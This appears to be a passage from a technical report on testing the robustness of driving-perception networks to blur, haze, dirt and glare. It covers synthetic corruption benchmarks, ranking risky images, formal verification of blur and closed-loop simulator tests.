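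Some of the worst examples involved a detector called MS-CNN under moderate blur and haze. Its confidence in a person dropped so far that continuing to detect them would have required lowering the confidence threshold and accepting between 1,000 and 100,000 times as many false detections per image. If the original threshold produced one false detection in 10,000 images, the new one would produce between one in every ten images and ten in every image, which would make a vehicle that brakes for each of them useless. These examples were the images with the largest changes, so they don't show how common such failures are.

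Pezzementi and colleagues also found that they could sometimes predict, without the depth data, how well a detector would withstand the depth-aware effects. This helps testers who have only single images, but they can't know in advance whether it will work in their case. Cruder effects are still useful for early screening. The *Haze Simulation Module* documentation for NRTK, a testing toolkit, recommends its haze effect for this purpose and states that the effect doesn't attempt full atmospheric physics.

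### Training on the test corruptions

Synthetic tests can become poor predictors of real performance if developers train a network on images from the same blur program that the tester uses. The network may learn to handle little beyond that program's blur, in which case its test score rises without any improvement on the road.

Fine-tuning a network on one type of distortion may not help it handle others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study by Vasiljevic and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough for a network to cope with other types, and that fine-tuning on several types could slightly lower its performance. They also cite a 2017 comparison of people and networks by Geirhos and colleagues, in which the benefits of fine-tuning on particular distortions did not carry over to others.

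An average over many corruptions can hide the fact that a model has improved on only a few of them. Suppose training a network on the three types of noise in ImageNet-C raises its accuracy by 25 points on each of them but doesn't change it on the other twelve corruptions, which include blur, frost and fog. Its average over all 15 rises by 5 points, which could be mistaken for a general improvement.

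The problem extends to training images that resemble the test corruptions. Wei and colleagues cite work by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), among others, as evidence that robustness to synthetic corruptions may not carry over equally to changes that look different. A developer who trains on Gaussian blur without ever running the defocus program has technically followed the rule. But both effects spread each point of light in all directions, so training on one probably prepares a model for the other.

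Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions and to say so if they do. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, colour saturation changes, and spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens. The first two closely resemble some of the test corruptions, so tuning on them may still inflate the final score. Spatter would be worth moving to the final test, since frost is the only one of the 15 test corruptions that imitates something stuck to the glass.

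A stricter rule is to hold out whole groups of corruptions. If a network is trained on noise and fog, the tester can evaluate it on blur and dirt. With four groups, a developer can also train the network four times, leaving out a different group each time, and test each version on the omitted group. This takes four times the computing power, but each result measures how well the training carries over to a type of corruption absent from the training data.

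Some training methods seem to help more broadly. Training a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and copies repainted in the style of artworks reduced its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%, although none of the 15 corruptions is an artistic style. *Benchmarking robustness in object detection* reports a similar benefit for detectors. These results are better evidence of general improvement than a gain from training and testing on blur would be, but both tests used synthetic corruptions.

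Gains from training on digitally altered images can disappear on real photographs. In the ImageNet-ES experiment, aggressive digital changes to the training images didn't help a ResNet-50 with rephotographed images, but training on rephotographed images did.

Networks trained on web data complicate the rule further. Some of the 44 classifiers in the 2026 experiment were trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures that must include many blurred and badly exposed photographs. For these networks, a tester can hold out specific images and specific programs, but not blur itself. Real photographs taken after training ended are a safer final test.

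### Using corrupted copies to choose what to photograph

Photographing every test image under dozens of camera settings takes a lot of work, so it would help to know beforehand which images are likely to cause failures. Wei and colleagues tested whether synthetic corruptions can identify these images. They used ImageNet-ES, which contains photographs of a screen, and ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains photographs of prints. Both show the same 1,000 original pictures. The screen photographs cover 54 combinations of camera settings and lighting, and the print photographs cover 162.

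For each of the 44 classifiers, the procedure on the 500 evaluation pictures was as follows:

1. Make 18 degraded copies of each picture, with nine types of corruption at severities 2 and 4. The types include defocus, motion blur, brightness and Gaussian noise.
2. Keep only the pictures that the classifier labels correctly when clean, so that every later failure is a harmful flip.
3. Average the probability that the classifier gives to the true class over the 18 copies.
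4. Rank the pictures from the lowest average to the highest, and count how many of the failures on real photographs belong to the first 20%.

If $p_c$ is the probability of the true class on the copy with corruption $c$, the score of a picture is

$$U = \frac{1}{18} \sum_{c=1}^{18} p_c$$

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident about a clean picture of a teapot and 85% confident about a clean picture of a bus. On corrupted copies, its average confidence falls to 50% for the teapot and 80% for the bus. A tester who goes by clean confidence would photograph the bus first, but the results on the corrupted copies suggest that the teapot is at greater risk.

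The photographs already existed, so Wei and colleagues could check each ranking against the complete results. The table gives the average share of failures in the riskiest 20% of photographs, under mild conditions.

| How the pictures were ranked | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |
| Average over 18 harmless changes | 60% | 37% |
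| Average over 18 corruptions | 67% | 45% |

If a classifier labels 450 clean pictures correctly and 17% of them, the average rate, fail when photographed on the screen, there are about 75 failures to find. Photographing 90 of the pictures would reveal about 15 failures if the pictures were chosen at random, 43 if they were chosen by the classifier's confidence on the clean versions, and 50 if they were chosen using the corrupted copies.

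Much of the predictive power therefore comes from clean confidence, which any ordinary test already provides. Adding the corrupted copies improves the prediction by 9 points in both experiments. That gain is modest, but it was positive on average for every one of the 44 classifiers. Wei and colleagues had explored the method on the same 500 pictures, which could have made it look better than it is, so they repeated the analysis on the other 500. The gains there were 11 points for the screen and 9 for the prints.

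The harmless changes were small shifts, rotations, zooms, mirror images and slight changes in brightness. They helped very little, so averaging over many versions of a picture doesn't explain the result. However, the corruptions were also stronger, causing errors on 6.5% and 13.7% of the copies at the two severities, compared with only 2% for the harmless changes. Their advantage may come from their strength as much as from their resemblance to what a camera does.

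The method also works with fewer copies. Six corruptions chosen at random gave 81% of the gain over clean confidence on the screen and 92% on the prints. Using a single corruption was unreliable, and the worst one did slightly worse than clean confidence. For the prints, the nine copies at severity 4 found 46% of the failures, a little more than all 18 copies did.

### Is the picture at risk, or its whole class?

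A low score might only show that a picture belongs to a difficult class. If classifiers confuse similar breeds of dog whenever image quality drops, every dog picture will have a low score, and a tester could get the same information from a list of difficult classes.

To check this, Wei and colleagues shuffled the scores among pictures of the same class, so that no picture kept its own. For example, if a class contained a mug against a plain wall and another half hidden on a cluttered table, this control would give each mug the other's score. If only the class mattered, the ranking would remain about as good as before.

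AUROC measures the quality of the ranking as the chance that a random picture the model fails on ranks as riskier than a random one it doesn't fail on. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. After the reassignment, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.55 on the screen and from 0.80 to 0.58 on the prints, so nearly all of the information was about the individual picture.

The evaluation half has only two or three pictures per class, so the score of another picture in the same class is a noisy estimate for the whole class. A fairer baseline is the class's average score, calculated from the other 500 pictures. That average identified 30% of the failures on the screen and 27% on the prints, better than chance but much worse than the individual scores.

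A report that lists only the average accuracy per class would therefore have lost most of what the tester needs for choosing pictures.

### Harsher conditions

Wei and colleagues graded each camera condition by the average accuracy of the 44 classifiers on the other half of the pictures: mild if it was at least 40%, severe if it was between 20% and 40%, and extreme if it was lower. The mild group therefore includes some fairly bad photographs. Of the 162 print conditions, 51 were mild, 25 severe and 86 extreme.

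The next table shows how well the ranking finds failures in each group when a tester photographs 20% of the pictures. "Best possible" is the share of failures that a perfect choice of pictures would find.

| Conditions | Pictures that fail | Best possible | Corrupted copies | Clean confidence | AUROC, corrupted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mild | 17% | 88% | 67% | 58% | 0.85 |
| Screen, severe | 68% | 32% | 25% | 24% | 0.65 |
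| Screen, extreme | 91% | 22% | 21% | 21% | 0.58 |
| Prints, mild | 36% | 64% | 45% | 36% | 0.80 |
| Prints, severe | 65% | 34% | 27% | 25% | 0.70 |
| Prints, extreme | 96% | 21% | 20% | 20% | 0.51 |

The gains in the lower rows are small for two reasons. First, when 96% of the pictures fail, a fifth of the pictures can't contain much more than a fifth of the failures, whichever method selects them. Second, the ranking itself gets worse, as the last column shows. It is still useful for prints under severe conditions, but under extreme conditions it is practically random.

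The ranking may lose accuracy in extreme conditions because they destroy nearly all the detail in a photograph. When a photograph is almost black, the classifier has little to work with, however well it coped with moderate blur, and the few pictures it still gets right may be lucky guesses. Testers don't need a ranking in these conditions anyway, because a handful of random photographs is enough to show that a classifier fails at an exposure of 1/1000 of a second in a dim room. The ranking is worth the effort in borderline conditions, where some pictures fail and others don't.

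### Predicting the accuracy of a whole model

A buyer comparing several models may care more about how accurate each model will be on real photographs than about which pictures it gets wrong. In a separate analysis, Wei and colleagues divided the 44 classifiers into ten groups, mostly by how they were trained, and fitted a regression on nine groups to predict that accuracy for the models in the tenth.

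Using accuracy and confidence on the corrupted copies reduced the average error of these predictions, compared with using clean accuracy alone, by 2.2 percentage points for mild screen photographs and 3.6 points for mild prints. Synthetic tests therefore provide information that an ordinary test does not about how whole models will perform on real photographs.

Matching each corrupted result to its clean counterpart was much less useful for this purpose. Wei and colleagues added paired measures, such as the label-change rate, to a regression that already used detailed unpaired results. The regression's average error fell from 3.4 to 2.3 points for prints but rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.0, for screen photographs. The paired measures also showed no reliable benefit for other targets, such as the share of confident mistakes.

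The two tasks differ because shuffling a model's results among its pictures leaves its average accuracy unchanged but makes a ranking of the pictures meaningless. Pairing can still improve a prediction about whole models, but it isn't essential.

The regression also relied on other models' results on the same kind of photograph to learn how synthetic accuracy relates to real accuracy. A tester may not have those results, and getting them requires collecting the photographs first. A synthetic score alone doesn't show how many points of accuracy a model will lose with a real camera.

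### From pictures on a screen to the road

Every real photograph in this experiment shows a still picture on a flat screen. The camera settings and the light were real, but there was no moving car, no depth and no dirt on the glass. A screen is also far dimmer than a low sun, so the experiment leaves out the glare that models handled so poorly on WildDash. It therefore supports using synthetic corruptions to anticipate mild exposure and sensor effects, but gives no direct evidence about smudges or motion blur.

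Classification is also simpler than detection. A photograph in ImageNet-ES has one correct label, whereas a street scene may contain twelve pedestrians, and a detector can miss one and find the rest. A natural extension, which Wei and colleagues didn't test, would be to score each pedestrian separately, for example by averaging the confidence of the pedestrian's box over the corrupted copies and counting zero for any copy where the box disappears.

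A comparable test for cars could use two cameras side by side, one behind clean glass and one behind dirty glass. The tester would add synthetic dirt to the clean camera's frames, then check whether the pedestrians that the detector scored lowest in those frames were the ones it missed through the dirty glass. The two views differ slightly, which matters little for distant objects but can change which part of a nearby pedestrian the dirt covers.

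Some of the failures may also be unavoidable. Wei and colleagues say that people have not yet checked whether the rephotographed pictures still match their labels. If nobody can recognise the object in a photograph, a wrong answer isn't a weakness of the model. This problem is greatest in extreme conditions, but even mild ones can hide a dark object against a dark background.

As with any hard test set, pictures chosen by this method exaggerate how often a model fails. In the example with 450 pictures, the model fails on 50 of the 90 chosen pictures (56%) when they are shown on the screen, compared with 17% of all 450. The ranking also uses one model's probabilities, so a tester comparing several models could photograph the pictures ranked riskiest for each model.

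## What do worst-case search, proof and closed-loop driving tests add?

Most tests with synthetic corruptions use a few fixed severities, so they can miss failures between them. Worst-case search looks for the most damaging setting for each image. Formal verification proves, for one image and one mathematical model of blur, that no setting changes the label.

Neither method shows whether a wrong output would make a car leave its lane. That requires a closed-loop test, in which the model's outputs steer a real or simulated vehicle and so change the next image. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) reports such tests in two simulators. In one of them, a lane-keeping network completed 84% of its drives under motion blur and 96% under defocus. But defocus did more harm than motion blur to a network that labels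 pixels.

### Between the fixed severities

Suppose a program can add motion blur in 15 lengths and at 180 angles. That makes 2,700 blurred versions of every image, and a typical benchmark includes about five. If 27 of the 2,700 change the model's label, five versions chosen at random have only a 5% chance of including one of them, compared with 64% for a hundred.

Testing every version is often practical. At 6 milliseconds per image, testing 2,700 versions of one image takes 16 seconds, and doing the same for 1,000 images takes four and a half hours. However, each further effect multiplies the number of versions. Adding 20 exposure levels for each blur gives 54,000 versions of each image.

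Some settings also produce identical pictures. If the program draws a three-pixel blur without blending between pixels, the 180 angles give only four different kernels: one horizontal, one vertical and two diagonal.

### Testing without new labels

Nobody could label thousands of versions of every image by hand. Metamorphic testing avoids the need by relying on a relation that should hold between two outputs. Slight blur doesn't change where the road goes, so it shouldn't change the correct steering angle either. A tester can therefore flag a large change in the model's steering without knowing which angle is correct. With $f$ as the steering output, the definition of stability from the second section becomes

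$$|f(T_k(x)) - f(x)| \leq t$$

where $t$ is a tolerance that the tester chooses.

DeepTest (Tian and colleagues, 2018) was an early tool of this kind for driving networks. Its changes to road images included blur, brightness, rain, fog, rotations and shifts. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) adopted DeepTest's rule that a steering angle counts as correct if it stays within a threshold of the original.

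The method works only if the assumed relation holds. If software shifts the picture sideways, the road appears in a different place, and a different steering angle may be correct. Lambertenghi and colleagues criticise DeepTest's rotations, shifts and shears for not corresponding to realistic driving. The relation also suits steering better than speed, because a car is right to slow down when its view gets worse.

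### Checking every version

For some kinds of change, a tester can check every possible version of an image, even if the amount of change can vary continuously. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced a method for this, called VeriVis, in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*. It works because pixel values are whole numbers. For example, brightness shifts of 10.2 and 10.4 give the same picture after rounding, so the tester only needs to check one of them.

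Only 200 brightness shifts between −100 and +100 need testing. Box blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours in a square, has nine sizes from 2 to 10 pixels. A small mask has 184 × 184, or 33,856, possible positions on an image 224 pixels wide. If the model's output passes the check on every altered version of an image, the model is stable for that image over the whole range. The tester doesn't need to see inside the model, so the method also works on commercial image-recognition services.

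The table shows how many versions failed, averaged over ten images. A failure is a changed label for ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and a change in output of more than 0.1 for Rambo, a network that predicts steering angles.

| Change | Versions per image | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 9 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Brightness | 200 | 43.0 | 23.2 | 89.7 |
| Mask position | 33,856 (Rambo: 40,592) | 1,699 | 3,961 | 65 |

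Ten images are too few to rank the networks, and a brightness shift of 100 is so strong that some failures are expected. It is more informative to look at which blur sizes and brightness shifts caused failures. In one box-blur example, every size above a threshold changed MobileNet's label. Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which brightness shifts caused failures, so a tester who checks only a few brightness levels can't assume that the levels in between are safe.

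A larger test ran MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet pictures with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Only 28.5% of the pictures passed at all four filter sizes. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%, so many of the pictures it labelled correctly must have been unstable.

Two of their other results are weaker than they look. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a search that follows the model's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. That figure counts every failing version of an image, though one is enough to show that the image is unstable, so it doesn't show that VeriVis found 64.8 times as many unstable images.

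Pei and colleagues also report that combining two changes caused more failures than the product of the separate counts. They infer that combinations create new failures, but the product is too low a baseline to show this. If 4 of 9 blurs and 23 of 200 brightness shifts cause failures on their own, the product is 92. Yet if a combination fails whenever either part would fail alone, 915 of the 1,800 combinations fail without any new interaction. Testing combinations is still sensible because blur and exposure errors often occur together.

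### Which images are unstable?

The number of failing versions varies greatly between images. Zhong and colleagues measured this with neighbour accuracy, the share of an image's versions, including the original, that the model labels correctly. If a model labels the original and four of five altered versions correctly, the neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

One study tested three networks on 50 random versions of each image, rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to three pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide in ten classes, the networks correctly classified about 90% of the original test images. But for 42% of the test images, they correctly classified less than 75% of the random versions, and for 20%, less than half.

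The three networks largely agreed on which images were unstable. For 60% of the CIFAR-10 images, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of them. This supports the idea that an image that is hard for one model is often hard for others. However, all three were convolutional networks trained on the same images, and a different kind of model might agree with them less.

High confidence on the original image did not guarantee stability. For one network, a confidence threshold identified about 1,200 of roughly 5,050 unstable images. A stricter threshold would have found more but also raised more false alarms.

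A better method was to make 15 random versions of each image and check whether the predicted labels were scattered over several classes. It found about 4,700 of the unstable images, with 257 false alarms. This is unsurprising because the method is a smaller version of the measurement it is meant to predict. It is still useful for choosing which images to search completely, because it takes little computation.

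These percentages are for rotations and shifts, so they don't carry over to blurred images. Zhong and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to driving, adding artificial rain and fog to simulated road images. Of the images whose steering output was originally correct, 45.8% had a neighbour accuracy below 75%.

### Proving that blur can't change the label

Random samples can't rule out a failure, and testing every combination becomes impractical when many settings vary at once. Formal verification instead calculates what a network can output over a continuous range of inputs. For blur, the difficulty is describing that range in a form the calculation can use.

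Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, describe it with one number, $z$. At $z = 0$ the kernel leaves the image unchanged, and at $z = 1$ it applies the full blur. In between, the kernel is a mixture of the two:

$$P(z) = zA + B$$

Here $B$ is the kernel that changes nothing, and $A$ is the full blur kernel minus $B$. For a three-pixel horizontal smear, $B$ is (0, 1, 0) and $A$ is (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). Convolution is linear, so the blurred image is

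$$I * P(z) = z\,(I * A) + I * B$$

The verifier calculates $I * A$ and $I * B$ once, and every pixel is then a straight-line function of $z$. In the sharp-edge example from the first section, with the values 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90, the two pixels beside the edge become $30z$ and $90 - 30z$.

The verifier then carries these expressions through the network. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds the two pixels, subtracts 80 and replaces any negative result with zero. The pixels add up to 90 whatever the blur, so the unit always outputs 10. If the verifier treated the pixels as independent, it could use only their separate ranges, 0 to 30 and 60 to 90. Their sum could then be anything from 60 to 120, and the unit's output anything from 0 to 40. Such ranges widen from layer to layer until the verifier can no longer prove anything.

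Most units are harder to handle than this one because their output bends where negative values are cut off. The verifier encloses the bend between straight lines, which makes the calculated output range somewhat too wide. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the range of $z$, for example into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and tries each part again. Splitting works well here because $z$ is the only number to split.

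Finally, the verifier compares the correct class's score with every other class's. If the correct class always scores highest, this proves that the label is stable over the whole range. Otherwise, the verifier may find a specific blur that changes the label, or it may run out of time.

### How many images pass

The largest network that Brückner and Lomuscio tested was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and selected 50 test images that it labelled correctly. The table shows the share of these images for which they proved that the label stays the same from no blur to full blur.

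| Length of smear | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 84% | 80% | 84% | 70% |
| 5 pixels | 60% | 52% | 68% | 46% |
| 7 pixels | 48% | 42% | 42% | 38% |
| 9 pixels | 38% | 34% | 34% | 42% |

The verifier found a blur that changed the label for each of the remaining images and never ran out of time, so the low figures are due to the network's weakness rather than the verifier's. When $z$ went only up to 0.2, between 88% and 94% of the images passed at every length and angle.

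The smears are large for such small images. Nine pixels are 28% of the image width, and the object usually fills most of the frame. A three-pixel smear on CIFAR-10 is roughly comparable to a five-pixel smear on a pedestrian 50 pixels wide in a driving image.

The direction of a smear can strongly affect the results. On handwritten digits, small networks passed 36 of 45 checks with a nine-pixel vertical smear but only 13 with one at 135 degrees. Length may explain part of the difference, because a diagonal line of nine pixels is about 40% longer than a vertical one.

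Brückner and Lomuscio also tried an earlier method, which lets each pixel take any value between the darkest and the brightest in its neighbourhood. A proof by this method would cover every averaging kernel of a given size. But it proved nothing for any of their networks, even with kernels three pixels wide, because most combinations of pixel values it allows are not blurred images.

### Why a proof covers only the modelled blur

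With $z$ at 0.5, the formula for a nine-pixel smear gives half the sharp image plus half the fully smeared one, which looks like a ghost image. A camera with half the exposure time would instead record a smear of about five pixels at full strength, which needs a different kernel. A proof for nine pixels therefore doesn't cover five or seven, and Brückner and Lomuscio need a separate run for each kernel. They ran 16 combinations of length and angle for motion blur, far fewer than the 2,700 in the first example.

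Each proof also covers only one image. If 84% of 50 images pass, the share of similar new images that would pass is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. The modelled blur is also simplified, as described in the first section, because it is uniform across the frame and is applied to finished pictures.

One way to make modelled blur more realistic is to use the sensor manufacturer's formula. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes this for a system that detects wildfires. The formula was too complicated for the verifier, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate it. The network takes four numbers (the target's horizontal and vertical position, its intensity and the spread of the blur) and produces a five-by-five-pixel patch. The verifier then checks the blur network and the detector as a single network. The result strictly applies to the imitation, not the original formula, although the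 researchers judge the blur network's error negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

Real images also contain noise. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) presents a verifier that allows blur and small independent changes to each pixel at the same time. The verifier proved between 156 and 185 cases safe, depending on the angle, with a fixed kind of motion blur alone, and between 53 and 126 with both kinds of change.

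This result is consistent with the earlier proofs, which covered fewer kinds of change, because allowing more changes can only reduce the number of safe cases. The noise is also worst-case, meaning every pixel can change in the most harmful direction, whereas sensor noise is random. The true figure for a noisy, blurred photograph probably lies between the two sets of figures.

Most verification covers only independent changes to pixels. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) points out that this leaves out coordinated changes such as filtering. The limits on adversarial patterns in the second section have the same gap.

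### From image errors to driving errors

How much an error on a single frame matters to a moving car depends partly on the errors in the frames around it. Suppose a smudge makes a steering network turn the wheels one degree too far to the left on every frame. A car with 2.7 m between its axles then follows a curve with a radius of about 155 m. If the car is 1.8 m wide and starts in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 m wide, it crosses the line after about 16 m, or 1.6 seconds at 10 m/s. If the error instead switches between left and right on every frame, the car hardly leaves its path. An offline test that reports only the average size of the error would give one degree in both cases.

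In closed loop, the network may also correct its own errors, steering back as the car drifts and its view of the road changes. But the drift may also produce a view unlike any in the training data, making the errors grow.

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested this with DAVE-2, a small network that learns steering and throttle by imitating a driver. They trained one version in the Udacity simulator and another in the Donkey Car simulator, which models a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. For each kind of image degradation, each version made 50 simulated drives, covering ten roads at five intensities. Software degraded every camera frame. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

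They also measured how the same kinds of change affected SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel, on computer-generated street images. SegFormer did not steer the car, but the table shows its mIoU beside the share of successful drives.

| Change to the image | SegFormer's mIoU | Udacity drives | Left lane / too slow (Udacity) | Donkey Car drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 0 / 0 | 100% |
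| Defocus | 0.57 | 96% | 1 / 1 | 100% |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 84% | 0 / 8 | 94% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.58 | 94% | 3 / 0 | 94% |
| Frosted glass | 0.62 | 70% | 15 / 0 | 94% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 3 / 1 | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 4 / 1 | 52% |
| Black patches | 0.65 | 58% | 16 / 5 | 66% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 35 / 0 | 96% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 0 / 2 | 100% |

Under motion blur, all eight failures in Udacity were time-outs and the car never left its lane, while all three failures in Donkey Car were lane departures. Udacity had two failures under defocus, and its higher count under motion blur could be partly due to chance.

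The black patches are the study's closest match to dirt on the glass. They hardly affected SegFormer, but with them the car failed on 42% of its drives in Udacity and 34% in Donkey Car. If the software draws new patches on each frame, they flicker, unlike dried mud, so real dirt might do more or less harm.

### What the success rate leaves out

A drive can count as a success even if the car swerves within its lane more than any passenger would accept. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured jitter, which is how fast the car's distance from the middle of the lane changes, relative to the lane's width. In the Udacity simulator, jitter was 2.8% with clean images, but on successful drives it rose to 12.6% with defocus and 46.0% with motion blur.

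The car's speed can change too. With Poisson noise (another name for shot noise), it completed all 50 Udacity drives but drove almost twice as fast, taking 50 seconds on average instead of 97. On a road with other traffic, speeding up like this could be more dangerous than stopping.

The times are harder to compare for changes that caused failures, because the successful drives may have been on the shorter or easier roads. Two of the reported averages for successful drives, 221 and 324 seconds, are also above the 200-second limit, so the times may not be fully reliable.

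### Why the offline scores didn't predict the drives

The study reports both segmentation and driving results for 31 kinds of change. Across these, SegFormer's mIoU has a correlation of only about 0.09 with success in Udacity and −0.15 with success in Donkey Car. A tester could therefore have learned almost nothing about how these cars would drive from how badly a change affected pixel labels.

Feedback between steering and camera is only one possible reason for the mismatch. SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks, and their different tasks or training images could also produce it. To isolate the effect of feedback, a tester would have to measure DAVE-2's steering errors on recorded frames and compare them with its performance when driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier studies that compared offline and closed-loop tests of driving networks and found offline tests inadequate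 for revealing failures of the whole system.

The two simulators didn't agree well either, with a correlation of about 0.30 between their success rates. Snow stopped 70% of the drives in Udacity and 4% in Donkey Car, while contrast changes did far more harm in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the vehicle models are a likely cause, since Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly. The two versions of DAVE-2 also learned from different images. So an 84% success rate under motion blur describes one network in one simulator, and a real car could do much better or worse.

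The 84% also cannot be converted into a length of smear, because the researchers set the intensities by eye. They increased each change until they could no longer understand the scene, then divided the range below that point into five equal steps.

Closed-loop tests also limit which effects a tester can use, because the software must degrade each frame before the next one arrives. In this study, it had 33 milliseconds per frame. Zoom blur took 96 milliseconds, so the researchers left it out, although it was among the most damaging corruptions for the vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested.

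DAVE-2 drove better in simulated bad weather after further training on degraded frames, and its success rate in rain rose from 42% to 78%. The largest reported gain was in the dark, from 5% to 85%, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The same table lists seven failures in the dark before retraining, and the other percentages fit a total of 14 roads.

All these drives counted as successful if the car followed the road to its end. A network that keeps the car in its lane behind a smudged windscreen may still fail to brake for a pedestrian, and a closed-loop test of that braking requires scenes in which someone steps into the road.

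## Can the system tell when its camera is impaired?

A car whose perception model misses a pedestrian behind a smudge can still avoid hitting her if other software detects the smudge in time. The car can then slow down, clean the lens or ask the driver to take over. But the detection software also makes errors, and the perception model's accuracy on degraded images doesn't measure them, so the detection software needs a separate test.

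The two tests also have to use the same images. Suppose a perception model fails on 50 of 100 images taken through dirty glass, and the dirt detector misses the dirt on 10 of the 100. The most dangerous images are those on which both fail, because nothing warns the driver. There could be anywhere from 0 to 10 of these, and counting them requires both results for each image.

### Where a warning can come from

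A soiling classifier is a network trained to recognise dirt or water in the image. Similar classifiers detect blur, glare or fog. These classifiers can raise an alarm before the perception model has missed anything, but they measure the state of the image, not how much it impairs perception. A large smear over the sky may trigger an unnecessary alarm, while a thin haze that hides a distant pedestrian may not trigger one.

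The perception model's confidence is easier to obtain, because the model already produces it. It can reveal images far outside the model's task, such as WildDash's negative test cases.

An object detector gives confidence scores only for the objects it detects. If a smudge makes it miss a pedestrian completely, it outputs no box and therefore no low score, just as it would for an empty road. A segmentation network gives a confidence for every pixel, but Wolf and colleagues found with simulated windscreens that this confidence can stay high while accuracy falls. For example, if blur lowered accuracy from 90% to 70% but average confidence only from 92% to 84%, an alarm set to go off when average confidence drops below 80% would not go off.

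Software can also look for signs of impairment by comparing frames over time. On a moving car, the brightness at each pixel changes as the scene passes, but pixels covered by opaque mud stay the same. By the mixing formula in the first section, dirt with a mask value of 0.8 lets through a fifth of the scene's light, so a pixel whose brightness normally varies by 30 units varies by only 6. This check needs a moving car and a varied scene, since a clear sky or a smooth road also changes little. A tracked vehicle that vanishes from the middle of the image is another warning sign, but this doesn't help if the model never detected the vehicle.

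A second sensor can help reveal when a camera is impaired. If radar shows a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera shows an empty lane, one of them is wrong. It may be the radar, which also produces false echoes, but the disagreement is still a reason to slow down. Both sensors can also fail together, for example when muddy spray covers them. Using several cameras on one car gives little protection against fog, because fog affects all of them.

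### Missed detections, false alarms and warning time

A missed detection occurs when the image is impaired and the detector raises no alarm. A false alarm occurs when the image is good enough and the detector raises one anyway. With $TP$ as the number of impaired images that the detector catches, $FN$ as the number it misses, $FP$ as the number of false alarms and $TN$ as the number of good images it correctly passes, the two rates are

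$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

When impaired images are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 0.5% of images are impaired, and a detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In 100,000 images, it raises 475 correct alarms and 995 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. Drivers who see that many false alarms may learn to ignore all warnings from the detector. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

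Neither rate shows whether an alarm comes early enough. The warning time is the time between the alert and the crash that would follow if nobody acted. If the car travels at speed $v$, the driver takes $t_r$ to react and the brakes slow the car by $a$ metres per second every second, the driver needs at least

$$t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

to stop before reaching a stationary object. At 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², that comes to about 3.6 seconds.

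### An accurate detector that warns too late

Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s for a minute in good light, then turns into a low sun whose glare hides a stopped vehicle 120 m ahead. If the car doesn't brake, it will hit the vehicle in 4 seconds. At 30 frames per second, its camera will have recorded 1,800 good frames and 120 impaired ones by then.

Detector A never raises a false alarm but takes 2.5 seconds to recognise the glare. It is wrong on 75 of the 1,920 frames, so its accuracy is 96.1%. Its alert comes 1.5 seconds before the crash, and the driver reaches the brake just as the car hits the vehicle.

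Detector B recognises the glare after 0.3 seconds and gives its alert 3.7 seconds before the crash, which is barely enough time. It also raises false alarms on 90 of the good frames. In total it is wrong on 99 frames, so its accuracy is only 94.8%. A tester who ranked the two detectors by their accuracy on single images would choose the other one, which warns too late.

Whether B is usable depends on how its false alarms are spread over time. If all 90 frames fall within three seconds, the driver sees a single false alarm. If they are scattered, the warning light flickers throughout the drive. Developers can suppress the flicker by requiring an alarm on, say, 60 frames in a row, but that adds 2 seconds of delay and cuts B's warning time to 1.7 seconds. It therefore makes sense to count false alarms as events per hour of driving and to measure them together with the delay.

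The delay matters less when soiling builds up slowly. A detector that takes a minute to recognise drying mud may be good enough if the mud takes an hour to accumulate, but it would be useless against sudden glare or a cloud of dust. In the example above, even an instant alert would come too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, because stopping would take about 4.6 seconds and only 4 are available. The car would have to brake on its own or have been going slower. With the same braking and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a driver who can see 50 m ahead has to stay below about 65 km/h to stop in time.

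### What the WoodScape scores measure

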